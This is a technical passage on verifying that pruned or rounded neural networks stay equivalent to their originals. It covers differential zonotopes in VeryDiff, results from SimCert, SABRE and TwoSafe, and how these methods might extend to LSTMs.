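A small network from *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* shows how this works for a pair. It has two inputs in $[0, 1]$ and computes

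$$\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2)\\
h_2 &= \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2)\\
y &= h_1 + h_2.
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose rounding changes the two weights on $x_2$ from 1 and −1 to 0.9 and −0.9. We write the inputs as $x_1 = 0.5 + 0.5s_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.5s_2$. Both networks receive the same inputs, so the only difference in the pre-activations comes from the changed weights:

$$\begin{aligned}
\delta^a_1 &= -0.1x_2 = -0.05 - 0.05s_2\\
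\delta^a_2 &= 0.1x_2 = 0.05 + 0.05s_2.
\end{aligned}$$

VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third, the differential zonotope, for their difference. To pass a difference through a ReLU, it checks the signs of the two matched pre-activations. The one for $h_1$ is never negative in either network, so the ReLU leaves that difference unchanged. The one for $h_2$ can have either sign in both networks, so all we know is that its output difference lies between 0 and $\delta^a_2$. VeryDiff covers these possibilities with a new variable:

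$$\delta^h_2 = \delta^a_2 - 0.05 + 0.05s_3 = 0.05s_2 + 0.05s_3.$$

When we add the two differences, the terms in $s_2$ cancel:

$$\delta^y = (-0.05 - 0.05s_2) + (0.05s_2 + 0.05s_3) = -0.05 + 0.05s_3.$$

This gives the range $[-0.1, 0]$, which is exact:

| Method | Bound on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the exact output ranges | $[-2, 2]$ |
| Subtracting the two networks' zonotopes | $[-0.57, 0.50]$ |
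| Plain difference intervals, as in DiffRNN | $[-0.1, 0.1]$ |
| Differential zonotope | $[-0.1, 0]$ |
| True range | $[-0.1, 0]$ |

Subtracting the two networks' zonotopes works much less well because each network's ReLU relaxation adds a separate variable, and these variables can't cancel. Plain difference intervals avoid that problem but lose the connection between the two neurons' differences.

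Each of the two matched neurons can be always on, always off or undecided, which gives nine combinations. In six of them, the new difference follows directly from expressions the analysis already has, while the other three need a new variable. This rule has the same role as DiffRNN's 12 cases for the sigmoid, but it returns an expression instead of an interval.

When VeryDiff has to split the input region, it halves the range of the input with the largest estimated influence on the outputs. The estimate includes the input's indirect effect through undecided neurons, since a narrower input range may settle whether they are on or off.

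### Pruning experiments

To test the differential zonotope, Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with and without it on pairs of original and pruned networks. The version without it subtracts the two networks' zonotopes. Each claim had a time limit of two minutes:

| Networks and changes | ε | Claims | Proved with differential zonotope | Proved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5–30% of units removed | 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 149 |
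| Digits, 5% of units removed | 1 | 701 | 352 | 23 |
| Digits, 21% or 51% of weights removed, then retrained | 1 | 3,200 | 484 | 106 |

The differential zonotope makes little difference on the collision-avoidance networks, probably because they have only five inputs, so splitting the input region does most of the tightening of the bounds. It makes a large difference on the digit networks, which have 784 inputs, far too many to split them all. DiffRNN's LSTMs have 561 or 784 inputs in total, so they resemble the digit networks in this respect.

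The digit experiments include both small changes to every pixel and arbitrary changes to 15 to 24 chosen pixels. The retrained copies were the hardest to verify. VeryDiff proved only 15% of the claims about them, even though they kept almost all of their accuracy. Some of the unproved claims are false, so slack in the bounds doesn't explain every failure.

Teuber and colleagues also merged each pair of feed-forward networks into one network and ran α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, on it. α,β-CROWN proved fewer claims than VeryDiff, which tracks the difference between the two networks. It proved 121 collision-avoidance claims compared with VeryDiff's 150, and 175 claims compared with 352 on the digit networks with 5% of units removed. On those digit networks, however, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples, 110 compared with 62.

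The comparison with NeuroDiff used a weaker claim that limits the change in only one output. On digits, NeuroDiff proved 410 of these claims and VeryDiff proved 457. This fairly small gap suggests that tracking differences at all matters more than the choice between linear functions and zonotopes.

When pruning removes a whole unit, the two networks no longer match neuron for neuron. Both VeryDiff and *SimCert* fill the gap with a unit whose value is 0. This also works in an LSTM. If all of a unit's weights and biases are 0, its cell gate outputs $\tanh(0) = 0$, so a cell state that starts at 0 stays there and the hidden state is 0 too. In a simple recurrent network with sigmoids, the unit would output $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so we would also have to set its outgoing weights to 0. In either case, the difference at a removed unit is as large as the original unit's value, so differential analysis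 helps only with the units that remain.

Teuber and colleagues left quantization out of these experiments because the available equivalence verifiers don't treat floating-point rounding rigorously. They note that another tool, QEBVerif, is designed for quantized networks and can't be applied directly to the pruned networks they tested. They describe QEBVerif as sound and complete; neither VeryDiff nor DiffRNN is complete.

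### Why class agreement gains nothing

Teuber and colleagues repeated the digit experiments, this time trying to prove that both networks always choose the same class. The differential zonotope now made the results slightly worse. With 5% of units removed, VeryDiff proved 885 of 1,199 claims with it and 895 without it. For the retrained copies, VeryDiff proved 1,401 of 2,400 claims with the differential zonotope and 1,433 without it.

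A bound on the difference may not be enough to prove class agreement, because the classes must also agree on inputs where the original barely prefers one class. Suppose the analysis shows that rounding reduces the lead of the original's top class by at most 0.2. If the original's lead can be as small as 0, this bound allows the copy's lead to be as small as −0.2, so the proof fails. Improving the bound to 0.1 doesn't help, because it still allows a negative lead. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits any differential method, not only zonotopes. Computing the differential zonotope also takes time that VeryDiff could otherwise spend on splitting the input region.

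Their solution is to require agreement only where the original is confident. A classifier's confidence in class $k$ is usually its softmax value, $e^{y_k}$ divided by the sum of $e^{y_j}$ over all classes. If this is at least $p$, with $p \ge 0.5$, then the score of $k$ leads every other score by at least

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

For $p = 0.9$, this is about 2.2. By the earlier $2\varepsilon$ condition, a proof of ε-equivalence with $\varepsilon = 1$ therefore guarantees the same class wherever the original's confidence is at least 0.9. We can apply this to the values of ε in the DiffRNN experiments:

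| Proved ε | Used for | Same class guaranteed if the original's confidence is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | activity LSTMs | 0.55 |
| 1 | simple digit networks | 0.88 |
| 2 | simple activity networks | 0.98 |

The condition on the lead is easy for a verifier to handle because it is linear in the scores, but it admits some inputs with confidence below $p$. With ten classes and $p = 0.9$, an input can have a lead of 2.2 over every other class and a confidence of only 0.5. A proof based on the lead therefore has to cover more inputs than required, and the extra inputs may make it fail.

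Teuber and colleagues tested this claim on small networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider. They removed 10% to 50% of the units from copies of the networks and retrained the copies. Of 1,600 claims, VeryDiff refuted 1,427 with counterexamples. It proved 77 of the others with the differential zonotope and 73 without it, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. The differential zonotope therefore added few proofs, but it can save a lot of time. For one pair at $p = 0.9$, VeryDiff finished in 300 seconds with it, but without it had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes.

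### Two inputs to one network

Other recent work compares two runs of the same network on slightly different inputs. The claim is called global robustness when it must hold for every pair of nearby inputs in a large region. The LSTM problem instead compares two networks with different weights on the same input.

The earlier formula $W'\delta^h + (W' - W)\,\mathbf{h}$ covers both problems. For global robustness, the weights are equal, so only the first term remains. The difference at the input is no longer 0, however.

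*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* therefore needs a different starting point from VeryDiff's. If an input lies in $[0, 1]$ and the two runs may differ by up to 0.1, it writes the two inputs as

$$0.5 + 0.45s_1 + 0.05s_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 + 0.45s_1 + 0.05s_3.$$

Both stay in $[0, 1]$, and their difference, $0.05s_2 - 0.05s_3$, stays within ±0.1. Using the same expression for both inputs and a separate variable for their difference would be unsound, because subtracting the expressions would give 0 and the analysis could ignore pairs of inputs that differ.

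The resulting tool, TwoSafe, handles networks with up to 500 ReLU units and inputs with up to 561 values, whereas the earlier method handled up to 15 units. Its starting point could also help with an LSTM pair if the device rounds the inputs as well as the weights. For inputs in $[-1, 1]$ rounded to an 8-bit grid, the copy's inputs would differ from the original's by at most about 0.004.

A way to refine difference bounds comes from Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. Their tool, SABRE, splits on the sign of the difference between two matched neurons. Suppose the difference before a ReLU lies in $[-0.2, 0.2]$. The difference after the ReLU always lies between 0 and $\delta^a$, and the usual linear bounds are

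$$0.5\delta^a - 0.1 \;\le\; \delta^h \;\le\; 0.5\delta^a + 0.1.$$

At $\delta^a = 0$, these bounds allow anything from −0.1 to 0.1, although the true value is 0. If SABRE considers $\delta^a \ge 0$ and $\delta^a \le 0$ separately, it can use 0 and $\delta^a$ as the bounds, which removes the slack at 0. The twin $\tanh$ neurons needed this kind of split, because it doesn't create a false case with the two neurons on opposite sides of 0.

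Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems. RaVeN, an existing tool, solved 115 without any splitting. SABRE solved another 204, while two methods that split on individual neurons solved another 93 and 98. SABRE estimates how much splitting each difference would improve the final bound, then splits the one with the largest estimate. When differences were chosen at random instead, splitting solved only another 116.

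The exception was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where SABRE solved 23 more problems, while the other two methods solved 28 and 31 more. When the two inputs could differ by only 1/256 per value, SABRE solved 5 and the others solved 16 each. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and the others solved 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues conclude that splitting on differences is less effective when the differences are small. They also note that their CIFAR-10 network had many more undecided neurons than the other image networks.

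This is a concern for LSTMs with 16-bit weights, whose differences are probably very small. Gate products are also a problem because the sign of the gate's difference no longer determines the sign of its effect. In the earlier forget-gate example, the copy's gate is never lower than the original's, but the change can still move the product by up to 0.0025 in either direction. An LSTM verifier would also have to split on the sign of the cell state, which is a value in one network.

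### Certificates that allow exceptions

*SimCert* guarantees that the output difference stays within ε on at least a share γ of the input region, measured by volume, rather than on the whole region. It first computes linear bounds on the difference, then uses a probability inequality to limit the share of the region where the difference can exceed ε.

To see how much easier this can be, suppose the difference in one score is a sum of 561 terms, one per input, and each term can be as large as 0.001 in either direction. The sum can reach 0.561, so a proof without exceptions needs an ε of at least that size. But it reaches 0.561 only when all the terms are at their limits with the same sign. If the inputs vary independently and uniformly, then by Hoeffding's inequality the sum exceeds 0.1 in size on at most 0.027% of the region, so we could certify $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for at least 99.97% of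 it.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each term. *SimCert* uses Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance and is often tighter when the difference varies little. In its example, the input is a single number, uniform on $[-1, 1]$, and the difference $\delta$ lies between $0.09x - 0.45$ and $0.03x + 0.40$. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees $|\delta| \le 0.5$ for only 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's for 23.6%. Both figures are far below the true share, which is at least 77.8%, because the lower line stays above −0.5 whenever $x$ is above about −0.56 and the upper line never exceeds 0.5. With hundreds of input dimensions, computing this share directly is much harder, and the inequalities become more useful.

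A share of the box's volume can differ from the share of inputs that people will give the network. The 561 activity statistics depend on one another, so real examples may fill only a tiny part of the box, and the differences could be large there. *SimCert* allows other input distributions, but someone has to choose and justify one. A worst-case bound needs no distribution and holds even if someone deliberately searches for the worst input.

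Random sampling is a simpler way to get a probabilistic result for an LSTM. If we run both networks on 3,000 random sequences from the region and never see a difference above ε, we can be 95% confident that the difference stays within ε on at least 99.9% of the region. This needs no linear bounds or gate rules. *SimCert*'s guarantee doesn't depend on a random sample, but extending it to LSTMs would require sound linear bounds on the differences of gate products.

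### Rules for gates and products

VeryDiff's published rules are for ReLU networks. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, the tool also handles copies of a network in which polynomials replace the original activation functions. Verifying an LSTM requires rules for sigmoids, $\tanh$ and products.

The sigmoid is the easier part when differences are small. In the forget-gate example, the original network's pre-activation lies in $[0, 1]$ and the difference $\delta^a$ lies in $[0, 0.02]$. The sigmoid's slope over the relevant range is between 0.195 and 0.25, so the gate's difference is $0.222\,\delta^a$ with an error of at most 0.0006. A new variable can represent this error.

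For the product, we can start from the exact formula $f'\delta^c + \delta^f c$, where $c$ and $\delta^c$ are the old cell state and its difference. The copy's gate $f'$ lies in $[0.5, 0.735]$, with its midpoint at 0.6175, and $\delta^f$ lies in $[0, 0.005]$, with its midpoint at 0.0025. Separating out the midpoints gives

$$f'\delta^c + \delta^f c = 0.6175\,\delta^c + 0.0025\,c + (f' - 0.6175)\,\delta^c + (\delta^f - 0.0025)\,c.$$

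The terms $0.6175\,\delta^c$ and $0.0025\,c$ are linear, so the zonotope can keep them as expressions in the existing variables. The last two terms are products of two varying quantities. Since $\delta^c$ is at most 0.01 in size and $c$ at most 0.5, together they are at most

$$0.1175 \times 0.01 + 0.0025 \times 0.5 \approx 0.0024,$$

and one new variable can cover them. The total range is about ±0.0098, slightly wider than the exact ±0.0093, but the rule requires no search and no dReal. About three quarters of that width also remains tied to earlier values, so it can cancel at a later step.

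Keeping these ties helps most over many steps. In the earlier rotating example, plain intervals give a bound of 0.12 after 20 steps, while a zonotope gives the true maximum of 0.00012 because it passes through linear steps exactly. In an LSTM, only the linear part of each step would benefit. The new variables add some slack at every step, and that slack can also grow if the copy's growth factor is above 1.

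The number of variables also rises with the sequence length. If we treat each gate product as a single operation and add one variable for it in each of the three zonotopes, every memory entry adds nine variables per step:

| LSTM | Input variables | Added variables | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 8, activity | 561 | 792 | 1,353 |
| 14 × 8, digits | 784 | 1,008 | 1,792 |
| 4 × 128, digits | 784 | 4,608 | 5,392 |

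For the 4 × 128 network, the coefficients of all cell and hidden states in the three zonotopes take up a manageable 33 megabytes or so. An LSTM with 256 units running for 100 steps would add 230,400 variables and need about 2.8 gigabytes. To limit the number of variables, an analysis could merge many small ones into one independent variable per state. This is sound, but the merged variables can no longer cancel between states, so some of the wrapping effect returns.

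The feed-forward experiments give mixed evidence about whether this would work. Teuber and colleagues found that differential zonotopes gave a smaller speedup on networks with four hidden layers than on networks with two, and they suspect that the wrapping effect is partly responsible. They recommend making networks wider instead of deeper if their equivalence will be verified. An LSTM is deep in this sense because a value can pass through a gate, a product, a $\tanh$ and another product within a single step. Over 11 steps, it can pass through up to 44 nonlinear operations in a row.

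The method's speedup is larger, however, when the weight changes are small. On small networks that classify rice grains, the median speedup was above 100 when the weights differed by less than 20 in total. If typical weights are around 0.1, rounding the 64,256 gate weights of DiffRNN's 3 × 64 activity LSTM to 16 bits changes them by only about 1 in total. The rice and activity networks are too different to compare closely, but 16-bit rounding is clearly a small change.

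The 14 × 8 digit LSTM would be a good first test because DiffRNN proved nothing about it and its 1,792 variables are few enough to keep without merging.
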